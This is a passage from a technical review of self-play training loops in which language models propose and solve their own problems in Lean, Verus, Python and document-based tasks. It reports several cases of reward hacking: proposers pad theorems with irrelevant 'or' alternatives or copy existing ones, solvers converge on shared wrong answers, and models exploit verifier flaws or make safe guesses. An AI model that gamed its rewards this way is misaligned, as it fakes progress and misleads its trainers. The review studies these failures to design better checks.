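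STP also filters out artificially hard theorems, which the proposer was expected to write because clutter can lower the pass rate as easily as a difficult idea can. It divides the length of the shortest correct proof by the length of the statement, and drops the 20% of statements with the lowest ratios, since a long statement with a very short proof is probably padded. However, because the filter always removes 20%, it would still keep 80% of the statements if all of them were padded.

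One printed example of the proposer's output illustrates padding. It asks the solver to prove two inequalities for positive numbers a, b and c that add up to 1. The first is a/a² + b/b² + c/c² ≥ 3/4. The second states that a sum of fractions such as 1/(a + b + c)² and 1/(b + c + a)² is also at least 3/4. The second inequality looks complicated but is trivial, because every denominator in the sum equals 1 and a single fraction is already larger than 3/4.

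### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues, including Dong and Ma, later ran a loop for much longer to see what eventually stops it. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), they argue that the proposer learns to hack its reward. If it is rewarded for theorems with low pass rates, it can also earn reward for needlessly complicated ones, which teach the solver little. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role, the guide, a language model that scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity.

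The goal of SGS is to prove as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 target theorems. Bailey and colleagues wanted these to be hard but provable. They started with a large public collection of machine-translated problems and removed those that two existing provers could prove easily, along with any whose negation one of these provers could prove. They then drew 5,000 of the remaining problems at random and discarded those that GPT-5 mini labeled unprovable.

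The solver, proposer and guide all start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained extensively on Lean. Each round runs as follows:

1. For every target that the solver has never proved, the proposer sees the target and writes one simpler theorem that should help with it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks them.
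3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The guide scores the new theorems, and the proposer trains on a reward that combines this score with the solver's results.

#### A reward with two factors

The proposer's reward for a new theorem is a product:

R = R_solve × R_guide

As in Absolute Zero, R_solve is 1 − s, where s is the solver's pass rate, unless every attempt fails, when it is 0. It is also 0 if s is in the top 30 percent of the batch.

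R_guide comes from three ratings. Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem has assumptions that its proof doesn't need and 0 otherwise. Then

R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of 0. A conclusion with a complexity of 3 or 4 gets 0 regardless of the other ratings. The highest possible score is 8.

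Here is how the product treats two theorems written for illustration. The target is some inequality about positive numbers a, b and c. One new theorem is a clean lemma, a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca. The other makes the same claim and adds two irrelevant alternatives, "or abc > a + 5, or a = 7b". The pass rates and the guide's ratings in this table are invented:

| Theorem | Proofs found | R_solve | R_guide (invented) | Reward |
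|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lemma | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 3.5 |
| Convoluted theorem, complexity rated 3 | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Convoluted theorem, complexity rated 2 | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | 2.6 |

On pass rate alone, the convoluted theorem would earn 0.875 and the lemma 0.5, so training would favor the convoluted theorem. Multiplying by the guide's rating reverses the order, even with the more lenient rating. It also makes the reward zero if either factor is zero, as when the solver never proves an elegant lemma, or when a theorem of ideal difficulty has a conclusion so tangled that the guide rates it zero.

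The formula is less strict about relevance. A clean theorem with no redundant assumptions scores 3 even if the guide rates its relevance 0, so the proposer can still get some reward for a theorem unrelated to the target.

### What happens without the guide

To test the guide, Bailey and colleagues repeated the run with R_solve as the proposer's only reward, while still showing the proposer the unsolved targets. Little seemed wrong for a long time, but after about four million attempted proofs the proposer began to write far more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove. The conclusions of these theorems had become long chains of alternatives joined by "or", which appeared in more than 80 percent of the new theorems but less than 10 percent of the targets. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. With the guide, both the share of theorems with such chains and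 the average length of conclusions stayed close to those of the targets.

This habit plausibly arises because adding "or" is a safe way to make a theorem harder. If A is provable, then "A or B" is provable for any B, so the proposer can add alternatives without risking a false statement, which would earn no reward. The solver has to work out which part to prove, and this lowers its pass rate without requiring any new mathematics.

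Without the guide, the solver had more material to train on but proved slightly fewer of the targets. The number of new problems with a useful pass rate is therefore a poor way to monitor such a loop, because it rose as the problems got worse.

Some complexity is useful, and a good filter has to allow it. For one target about the sides of a triangle, the proposer trained with the guide wrote a related theorem that assumed an order for the side lengths. A proof that handles each possible order separately needs results like this. For the same target, the proposer trained without the guide wrote a convoluted statement full of alternatives.

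The guide changes only what the proposer learns to write. If the solver proves a convoluted theorem, it can still train on the proof. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) therefore calls the guide a soft signal, as opposed to a gate, which would keep the theorem out of training.

### Showing the proposer the targets

In another version, the proposer had no guide and was not given the targets. Instead, it was given a fixed prompt to write an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics. It learned to write many theorems that were difficult for the solver, but the solver proved no more targets than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning without invented theorems.

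This version did much worse than the one without a guide, mainly differing from it in that the proposer doesn't see a target. Pointing the proposer at unsolved problems therefore seems to matter more than judging the quality of its theorems. This may also explain why loops without targets, such as Absolute Zero, have trouble sustaining their gains. However, a fixed prompt could also have hurt this version by making the theorems too similar.

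Bailey and colleagues also tried freezing the proposer, the simplest way to stop it from drifting. AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, likewise uses a fixed Gemini model to write variants of a problem. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the frozen proposer was better than none but worse than a proposer trained without the guide. The solver gradually mastered the kinds of theorem the frozen proposer wrote, so fewer new theorems were suitable for training, and the loop turned back into ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets.

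In Absolute Zero, by contrast, training the proposer added only 1.4 of the 7.0 points gained. The difference may come from the length of the training runs. An untrained proposer can write enough suitable problems for a few hundred steps, and its limits show only once the solver has exhausted those problems.

### When the solver stops varying

A proposer can also fail because of how the solver trains. CISPO, an algorithm from MiniMax, compares attempts within a group as GRPO does. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with it, the solver's entropy collapsed, and repeated attempts at a theorem nearly always had the same outcome. The proposer then had almost nothing to learn from, because it earns no reward when the pass rate is 0 or 1.

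If the solver proves a theorem with probability 0.3 on each attempt, the chance that all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail is about 6 percent. If the probability falls to 0.02, the chance rises to 85 percent, so the proposer usually gets no reward, however good the theorem is.

With CISPO, adding the proposer and the guide made essentially no difference to the solve rate that the fitted curves predicted for a long run. The rule that worked is the one in step 3 above, which the paper calls REINFORCE½. It raises the probability of correct proofs of harder theorems and doesn't train on the rest. When Bailey and colleagues used this rule on the targets alone, entropy still fell, but more slowly than with CISPO. In the full loop, entropy stayed stable.

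They suggest that the two roles support each other, since new theorems keep the solver's attempts varied and varied attempts give the proposer a usable reward. That would make the loop fragile, because a failure in either role removes what the other needs. They think CISPO could still work with a reward for entropy or a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but they didn't test either.

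Chae and colleagues had already found entropy collapse in every Absolute Zero run they examined. The Lean experiment adds a reason to worry about this collapse even when the solver's accuracy looks fine.

### How large is the effect?

Bailey and colleagues compare versions by their cumulative solve rate, the share of targets that the solver has proved at least once since training began. To estimate where each version would end up, they fit a curve:

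R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the number of attempted proofs so far, and R_C is the cumulative solve rate at that point. R₀ is the solve rate at the start of the fit, and A is the asymptote, the level the curve approaches. C_mid is the number of attempts at which the curve has covered half the distance from R₀ to A, and B determines how quickly it covers the rest. If B is 1, the curve has covered 91 percent of the distance at ten times C_mid. The fit leaves out the first 100,000 attempts, when the solve rate rises unusually fast.

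The asymptote is 67.1 percent with the guide and 65.5 percent without it. The 1.6-point difference is about 53 of the 3,323 targets.

When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main run's curve 100 times, each time with a random half of the data, the asymptote varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 percent, so they advise caution about smaller differences. The guide's effect is only slightly larger than that. If both asymptotes are uncertain by 1.1 points and the errors are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 1.6 points, which is as large as the difference itself. Removing the last 30 percent of the data also lowered the main run's asymptote by 1.6 percent. None of these checks measures how much the result would vary between training runs, because only repeated runs could do that.

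The curves provide some further support, because the version with the guide was ahead throughout training. But a cumulative solve rate can't fall, so a lead gained early by chance tends to last, which weakens this evidence.

SGS's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is better supported. Its asymptote is 7 percent higher than that of the best version without invented theorems. After four million attempts, that version had proved 59.5 percent of the targets and left 1,346 unproved. SGS eventually proved almost a tenth of those 1,346, although it had eight million attempts. Most of the advantage remains when the guide is removed.

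The guide clearly prevents the theorems from becoming convoluted, but its measured benefit to the solver is small. That benefit might grow in a longer run, since the theorems deteriorated only after about four million attempts. The fitted curves can't show whether it would, because they assume that each version's current trend will continue.

#### A prompt tuned by hand

After a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the proposer's theorems, identified their flaws, and revised the guide's prompt to penalize them. The guide's rubric therefore reflects the researchers' judgment of what makes a good theorem, not the model's. The final version explicitly gives a high complexity rating to conclusions with several unrelated alternatives, so it is unsurprising that chains of "or" stayed rare. Their rarity doesn't show that the guide can recognize a useful theorem.

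Bailey and colleagues' central hypothesis is that language models can judge whether a smaller problem will help with a larger one. The ablation that removes the guide doesn't isolate this ability, because it removes the ratings of relevance, complexity and redundancy together. A short program that rejected long conclusions might achieve part of the guide's effect.

The model used as the guide originally followed the format instructions for scoring only 54.7 percent of the time, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, then kept it fixed. After 200 rounds, the proposer had not learned to exploit the guide, and the average guide score stayed high. But Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed guide won't be enough for the hardest problems. They propose training it on data showing which theorems were soon followed by a proof of their target.

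Such records would need careful interpretation. Among the last 300 targets that SGS proved, the theorems invented for a target were suitable for training more often as its proof approached. One would expect this if the invented theorems were helping the solver reach the proof, but also if the solver were simply improving, since it would then prove an easier version of a theorem before the theorem itself.

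#### Comparison with a model 96 times larger

After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, the largest model in the same family, proved with four attempts at each. Bailey and colleagues call this a yardstick, and it should be treated only as one, because the small model had about 1,600 tries at each target (200 rounds of eight) and trained on its successes along the way. The large model might also have proved many more with that many tries.

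Still, the proofs were real, and the model had no solutions to these theorems to copy. Someone who wants to prove a particular list of theorems may not care how many attempts it takes. But the comparison doesn't show that the small model has become the better prover on theorems it hasn't practised.

SGS also overtook STP on the same targets after about a million attempts. Bailey and colleagues ran STP's released code with a larger batch size and a learning rate chosen from their own tests of expert iteration. The crossover fits their view that a proposer's weaknesses appear late and that short runs can favor the wrong method.

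### Copies and dead ends

A reward that favors relevance can cause the opposite problem, by leading the proposer to copy existing theorems. In programming, *CompassPlay* rewards the proposer for moving the solver in the same direction as a set of reference problems. In Lean, it uses the solver's own verified proofs as the reference. The proposer also sees the theorems they prove and can learn to copy them, because a copy moves the solver in almost exactly the rewarded direction but adds nothing new. Giving more weight to novel theorems reduced the copying. The method then proved as many theorems as a difficulty-based reward had in 150 iterations, with 40 percent fewer GPU-hours.

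Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, represent theorems as points in a network where related theorems are neighbours. They prove that if the network is well connected, a proposer that moves at random between neighbouring theorems is enough to make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. This result also relies on assumptions about what a trained solver can prove, which may not hold when training a language model. Real proposers tend toward artificially complex theorems that aren't fundamental to anything else, so Chen and Li define a measure of diversity, based on how similar neighbouring theorems are, and a proposer that increases it step by step.

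### Propose, Solve, Verify

Formal verification works for programs as well as theorems. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write code in the programming language Rust. The proposer writes a specification, which states what inputs a function may receive and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the function and the hints needed to prove it correct, and a tool called Verus checks whether the function meets the specification for every permitted input.

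Unit tests are much weaker. If the only test of a program for recognizing primes is whether it accepts 3, a program that accepts 3 and nothing else will pass. Verus rules this out, but it only checks the program against its specification. For example, the specification for finding the largest number in a list has to require that no element is larger than the result and that the result is in the list. Without the second condition, a function could pass by always returning the largest number the computer can represent.

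Verus also rejects some correct programs, because no tool can prove every true fact about programs in a general-purpose language. GRPO would make the solver less likely to write a correct program that Verus failed to verify, so Wilf and colleagues instead trained the solver only on programs that passed.

The proposer is not trained. Its prompt contains 12 earlier specifications, each labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's pass rate in ten attempts, and an instruction to write a new one at a given level. The examples change every round. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on a single attempt. The AlphaVerus column is for an earlier method that relies on prompting, and the next column is for expert iteration without invented problems.

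| Test | Starting problems | AlphaVerus | No invented problems | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Dafny2Verus | 6.5 | 11.0 | 25.3 |
| HumanEval | Dafny2Verus | 7.2 | 11.0 | 16.2 |
| Dafny2Verus | The test itself | 24.1 | 34.5 | 65.6 |
| MBPP | The test itself | 6.5 | 3.8 | 36.8 |
| HumanEval | The test itself | 7.2 | 5.6 | 19.1 |

In the last three rows, the model practised on the test problems without seeing solutions, much as SGS practises on its targets. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 9.6 times, comes from one of these rows, MBPP. Expert iteration did worse on MBPP than prompting alone, so comparing self-play with it makes self-play look better than it is. The first two rows are a better guide to general ability, and self-play still did much better in both.

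Wilf and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The full system averaged 43.3 percent over nine scores, which include results for five and ten attempts:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full system | 43.3 |
| No difficulty labels in the prompt | 40.9 |
| Same examples in every prompt | 38.7 |
| Solver trains on unverified programs | 27.9 |

Verification made by far the largest difference. Without it, the solver trained on every program it wrote, and its single-attempt scores lost most of the gain from self-play, falling to roughly what expert iteration had achieved without invented problems.

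Fixed examples hurt because the proposer repeated itself. Only 29 percent of its specifications were unique, compared with 45 percent when the examples changed. This left the solver with less than half as many solvable problems, so the loss may come from less practice as well as less variety. The difficulty labels had only a weak effect. The solver's pass rate averaged 55 percent on problems meant to be easy and 36 percent on those meant to be hard, and the pass rates for the two groups overlapped heavily.

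Spreading the problems over more rounds also helped. With 1,000 invented problems in total, the score on Dafny2Verus was 21.0 percent when they were all used in one round and 42.3 percent when they were split over five. But the solver retries all the earlier problems in every round, so five rounds also take more compute.

The ICML 2026 summary of *Propose, Solve, Verify* suggests that AI could teach itself in any field where correctness can be checked mathematically. The experiments support this for short runs. Because the proposer has no reward, it can't learn to exploit one, and Wilf and colleagues report no drift toward convoluted specifications. But SGS also did well with an untrained proposer until the solver had mastered the problems that proposer could write. Changing the examples in the prompt may delay this point, but only a much longer run would show by how much.

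## An experiment that separates filtering from reward

In Lean and Verus, the same software can reject malformed problems and check solutions, so it is hard to tell how much each function contributes. Pu, Weng and colleagues separated the two in *Survive or Collapse* (2026), using a loop much like Absolute Zero. They turned the gate that filters problems on or off and independently varied the proposer's and solver's rewards. They conclude that the loop's survival depends on the gate, and that improving the reward without a gate does not fix the underlying cause of collapse.

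### The design

Qwen3-4B-Base acts as both proposer and solver and trains with GRPO for up to 700 steps. The proposer writes a Python function, an input and a claimed output. The solver makes 16 attempts to predict the output.

The gate works much as in Absolute Zero, admitting a program to the training pool only if it runs successfully and returns the same output twice. With the gate off, every proposal that the software can parse enters the pool. Each role can have either of two rewards:

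- **Grounded solver:** an answer earns 1 if it matches the output from running the program and 0 otherwise.
- **Intrinsic solver:** an answer earns the share of the 16 attempts that agree with it, whatever the program really returns.
- **Grounded proposer:** a problem earns 1 minus the solver's pass rate in eight further attempts, with the real output as the answer key.
- **Intrinsic proposer:** the formula is the same, but the answer key is the output that the proposer claimed.

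By this formula, unlike Absolute Zero's, a problem that defeats every attempt earns the full reward.

Python has quirks that could cause a collapse by themselves, so Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a twin task in a small language with 15 operations and two whole-number variables. For example, ADD(MUL(x, 2), ABS(y)) equals 10 when x is 3 and y is −4. An expression either fails or returns exactly one whole number. The gate for this task rejects any expression that fails on any of 25 test inputs, as DIV(x, y) does when y is 0.

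The twin task is also meant to remove any advantage from pretraining, but some must remain, because the model already solved about 53 percent of the twin test problems before training, compared with 14 percent of the coding problems.

### Results with and without the gate

The table gives accuracy on test problems near the end of training:

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Coding | Twin task |
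|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On coding, all three gated runs learned and all four ungated runs ended below 0.01. The same split appeared in tests of finding an input for a given output and of writing code.

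With the gate on, the choice of reward made little difference. The fully grounded run finished only 0.04 ahead of the fully intrinsic one. The fully intrinsic run's rise from 0.14 to 0.67 was probably another case of a base model learning to use and present what it already knew.

The twin results are closer together, and each comes from only 150 test problems, so its standard error is about 0.04. Pu and colleagues describe the ungated run, which scored 0.58, as staying at its starting level and the gated run, which scored 0.60, as learning, but they differ by three problems.

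### Two routes to collapse

#### Agreement on wrong answers

As with R-Zero's majority vote, an intrinsic solver can earn the maximum reward by giving the same wrong answer in every attempt, and training then doesn't correct the mistake.

Pu and colleagues track this failure with a measure they call the intrinsic-grounded gap:

gap = average agreement reward − accuracy

These invented cases show how it behaves with 16 attempts at one problem:

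| Answers | Agreement reward | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 8 correct, 8 wrong in different ways | 0.28 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| 8 correct, 8 with the same wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 16 with the same wrong answer | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

A gap near 1 therefore means the solver's answers agree almost completely and are almost always wrong. A gap near 0 is less informative, because it can occur when half the answers share a mistake. In both ungated coding runs with an intrinsic solver, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps. With the gate on and both rewards intrinsic, it stayed near 0.

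#### Programs with ambiguous outputs

A grounded solver can't earn reward by agreeing on a wrong answer, but the coding runs that used one also collapsed. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things like how decimals are displayed, side effects, or Python's partly random ordering of some collections.

Suppose a function puts the words "red", "green" and "blue" in a set and returns them as a list. Python can return them in a different order each time it starts. If all six orders are equally likely, a solver that understands the function still matches the recorded answer only one time in six. The solver's reward then depends on luck, and the proposer earns an average of 0.83 for a problem that teaches nothing. The gate would usually reject this program, because two runs would give the same order only one time in six.

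Random rewards explain why the solver didn't learn, but they don't fully explain why its accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero, since they should favor no particular answer. The ungated pool also admits programs that crash and have no correct output, and the paper doesn't specify what reward a grounded solver gets for them. If training rewarded some stock answer to these programs, the solver might have started giving it for every program.

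Ambiguous outputs can't occur in the twin task, where the grounded solvers stayed close to their starting accuracy even without a gate. The intrinsic solvers still got worse, as one would expect, because they can agree on a wrong answer even when the problem is clear.

### Why a grounded proposer can speed up the collapse

The coding run with an intrinsic solver and no gate collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer's reward was grounded. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They explain that a grounded proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, which make it easiest for the solver to agree on a wrong answer.

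This explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper's other claim that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous programs. The reward formulas suggest a simpler explanation. A grounded proposer earns the most for problems where the solver's answers differ from the real output, so it learns to write more of them. A grounded solver would benefit from these problems because its reward would favor the right answers. An intrinsic solver's reward doesn't correct it this way, so each new problem can reinforce a shared mistake. Once all 16 attempts agree on a wrong answer, both roles earn the maximum reward, so the reward no longer pushes either to change.

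The evidence for the paradox is thin because it comes from comparing how quickly two coding runs reached the same result. In the twin task, the run with the grounded proposer finished at 0.38 and the one with the intrinsic proposer at 0.18, so a grounded proposer didn't lead to a worse result there.

### Letting some invalid programs through

Pu and colleagues next tried a leaky gate, which admitted every valid program and let each invalid one through with probability ε. They tested seven values of ε from 0 to 1, always with intrinsic rewards for both roles.

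With a leak of 5 percent, the gap on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new problems of the same kind barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy on the new problems was still 0.651 at a leak of 20 percent, but fell to 0.004 at 40 percent.

A broader validation score, which included easier and different tasks, hid this collapse. At 40 percent it was 0.329, slightly above its level before training but below the 0.619 reached with the strict gate. It fell below its starting level only at 70 percent. The training gap gave a much earlier warning, but computing it requires real outputs, which an intrinsic loop is not supposed to need.

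The share of invalid programs in the pool depends on both the leak rate and how many proposals are valid. If half of the proposals are valid, a 40 percent leak makes invalid programs 29 percent of those admitted. If training then lowers the valid share to a tenth, the same leak makes them 78 percent. Pu and colleagues attribute the sudden collapse to a feedback loop of this kind, in which bad problems change the proposer so that it writes more of them.

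### Running out of new problems

Even with a strict gate, learning eventually stopped. The fully grounded run improved quickly for about 160 steps, while new problems kept arriving, and then more slowly until about step 440 by reusing old problems.

Late in the strict-gate run with intrinsic rewards, only about 0.7 percent of proposals entered the pool, or roughly one new problem from the 128 proposals at each step. The paper attributes this to a requirement that problems match the solver's level, although its formal definition of the gate covers only whether a program runs reliably. The proposer could still write valid programs, but few of them matched the solver's level.

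One run tested whether a small leak is a reasonable way to let in more variety once the solver has stabilised. It used a strict gate for 150 steps and then a 5 percent leak. Its accuracy matched that of the strict-gate run until step 400, but was 0.420 compared with 0.674 at step 450, and 0.481 compared with 0.686 at step 500.

So the leak didn't help, but the size of the drop is odd, because a 5 percent leak from the beginning had lowered accuracy by less than 0.01. Late leaks may be more harmful, or repeated runs may differ far more than the smooth results of the leak experiment suggest.

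### Errors on a fixed set of problems

With a fixed set of problems, training can often survive a verifier that makes many mistakes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how the mistakes affect GRPO. Their theory depends on Youden's index:

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

A verifier that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones has J = 0.7. This is also how much more reward a correct answer earns on average. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, it changes during training at the rate

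dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. For a model that starts with half of its answers right, the verifier with J = 0.7 slows learning to about 70 percent of its normal speed. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", because in theory the model still reaches the same final accuracy.

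Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with artificial errors in the rewards, and found the predicted change of direction at J = 0. But training runs are finite, so slow learning can still mean a lower score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Rad and colleagues' model scored 20.8 with a perfect verifier. With J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

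Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 Python problems. They randomly inverted the test results for all of the model's attempts at a problem. When they did this 20 percent of the time, the average score was within one point of the 89.0 reached without inversions, and at 30 percent it was two points lower. Performance dropped substantially at 40 percent and above. They used only 90 validation problems and warn against reading these figures as a general limit.

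An inversion changes the sign of every advantage in the group. If it happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one. At 30 percent, the average advantage shrinks to 40 percent of its normal size but keeps the correct sign. Errors that affected single attempts did more damage, although these comparisons used few runs. At a rate of 10 percent, they lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4, while inverting whole groups at the same rate lowered it to 89.1.

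Tolerance of reward errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40 percent of questions inverted, compared with 75.9 without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent.

#### Errors a model can learn to exploit

Random errors are relatively harmless because a model can't learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can learn to cause errors matters more than the error rate. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent when the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Plesner and colleagues saw a milder decline when they replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The judge's rewards kept rising while the true score fell from 70.4 to 65.2.

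Researchers can correct for some regular errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust each update using an estimate of how often the verifier rejects correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this adjustment raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the rejections depended on the answer's format. The method assumes stable error rates, and nobody had tested it against errors that a model can exploit.

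#### Does self-play tolerate less error?

Pu and colleagues argue that it does. They treat the gate as a verifier with J = 1 − ε, where ε is the leak rate, so a 40 percent leak has J = 0.6. Plesner and colleagues' 20 percent inversions also have J = 0.6, but they lowered accuracy by less than a point, while the leak brought it close to zero.

But one value of J measures how well the gate sorts programs, and the other measures how well a verifier grades answers. In the leak experiment, the solver's reward for an answer was the share of attempts that gave it. If 15 of 16 attempts share a wrong answer and the other is right, each wrong answer earns 15/16 and the right one earns 1/16. The reward itself then has a J of about −0.9, and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that wrong answers will take over. The leak result therefore doesn't show that self-play needs a higher J. A fair comparison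 would add the same random errors to a grounded solver's reward, once with fixed problems and once with a live proposer.

The ungated coding runs with grounded solvers are better evidence for Pu and colleagues' argument. A fixed dataset contains a limited number of faulty problems. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which weak unit tests accepted some wrong programs, but this error didn't grow over 800 steps. A live proposer can keep writing problems that expose the verifier's weaknesses, and rewarding it for problems the solver gets wrong encourages this.

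### Does filtering matter more than reward?

The gate's effect on the coding task is too large to dismiss as luck. But the experiment covers one small model and two closely related tasks, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs with different random seeds. The only seed it lists controlled which invalid programs leaked through.

The claim that no reward is enough without a gate also does not hold on the twin task. There, a grounded solver survived without a gate, and the loop collapsed only when it had both an intrinsic solver and no gate. Chen and colleagues say in their survey that the loop collapses whenever either gating or grounding fails, but neither task shows this, because the gated loop learned with purely intrinsic rewards on both.

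Pu and colleagues also did not test some rewards that might serve the same purpose as the gate, such as Absolute Zero's penalty for invalid proposals or a guide model like the one in Lean. They left out one of the eight combinations in their design, a gated run with an intrinsic proposer and a grounded solver.

A strict gate may not be enough in a longer run. The gated runs here lasted at most 700 steps, and the most stable majority-vote run by He and colleagues collapsed after about 1,000, even though it used competition problems, which also have definite answers. The gated runs may also have been stable partly because so few new problems arrived. He and colleagues avoided collapse with small sets of problems, which may be because training on fewer problems changes the model less. In their measurements, 600 steps on 32 problems moved a model only about half as far from its starting point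 as 600 steps on 512.

Rewards can also fail when the problems are clear. In *PhysEvolve* (2026), a model trained on physics problems received partial credit for answers close to the right one. When it had to predict what would happen next, its average reward was 0.373, but it never gave an exactly correct answer in 100 rounds. On two other kinds of problem, its average rewards were 0.664 and 0.787, while exact accuracy stayed below 7 percent. The model had learned to make safe guesses, such as the middle value on a scale.

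The gated loop with intrinsic rewards still relies on an outside check, because the gate runs every program. This guarantees that a single reliable answer exists, although the solver isn't given that answer. R-Zero's gate only counts the solver's votes, so it can't guarantee this for questions written in words.

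## Giving the loop outside material: documents, search results and human examples

R-Zero's proposer can write a question about any subject, but it has the same information as the solver, so neither can supply reliable reference answers. One remedy is to give the proposer material that the solver can't access. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a web document, and later systems use human-written problems, a search engine or a simulated environment.

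### SPICE: questions from documents

SPICE, developed at Meta, trains one model in both roles. It uses 20,000 documents, half of them about mathematics and half about general subjects. Each turn has three steps:

1. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question with an answer taken from it. The question either has four options or asks for a short answer, such as a number or a name.
2. The solver attempts the question eight times without seeing the passage.
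3. A program compares each attempt with the proposer's answer, and training updates both roles.

The passage gives the proposer an advantage over the solver. If the passage is about eclipses, for example, the proposer can look up the relevant distances and ask a question that the solver has to work out, so the question can be hard to answer but still easy to mark.

If p is the solver's pass rate, the proposer's reward is

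r = exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The reward is 1 if four of the eight attempts are correct, 0.82 for two or six, 0.37 for one or seven, and 0.04 for none or all. An invalid question gets a reward of −0.1.

Multiple-choice questions let the proposer earn reward by asking about obscure details that nobody could work out. A solver that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, which gives the proposer an average reward of about 0.68, roughly two-thirds of the maximum.

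#### Gains with and without documents

The table shows average scores on 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The fixed proposer is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads the same documents but doesn't learn during the run.

| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | Fixed proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
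| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE beat the fixed proposer by 2 to 4 points, so a small proposer that adapts to the solver seems more useful than a large one that doesn't.

Some of the results are odd, though. In 19 of the 44 individual comparisons, SPICE's score equals the best competing score to one decimal place, even on some tests with thousands of questions. The paper also reports scores for a version of SPICE that uses Absolute Zero's proposer reward. These match the scores of the separate Absolute Zero system on all 11 tests, so they probably don't measure the effect of the reward.

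In the ablation on Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score rose from 35.8 to 43.9 with documents and to 40.7 without them, so documents account for about three of the eight points gained. Removing the documents takes away both new topics and the answer key, so this experiment can't show which matters more.

The choice of documents also matters:

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
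| Before training | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Mathematics only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Mathematical documents alone raised the general score by only two points. This kind of loop improves the model mainly in the subjects its corpus covers, so someone still has to decide what the model should learn.

#### Copied facts and unchecked answers

Early in training, the proposer used a passage about the solar system to generate a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. By step 480, it used the same passage to generate a question about how far an alien planet is from its star, given that the planet's moon exactly covers the star during an eclipse. Calculating the answer takes several steps, but the alien moon and star are the same sizes as ours, and the correct option is the Earth's distance from the Sun, 149.6 million kilometres. A solver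 could choose that familiar number without doing the calculation.

Liu, Jin and colleagues say that documents keep the training factually accurate, but don't report how often the proposer's answers are wrong. The proposer may misread a document, or the document may contain an error, and the solver would then earn reward for repeating the mistake.

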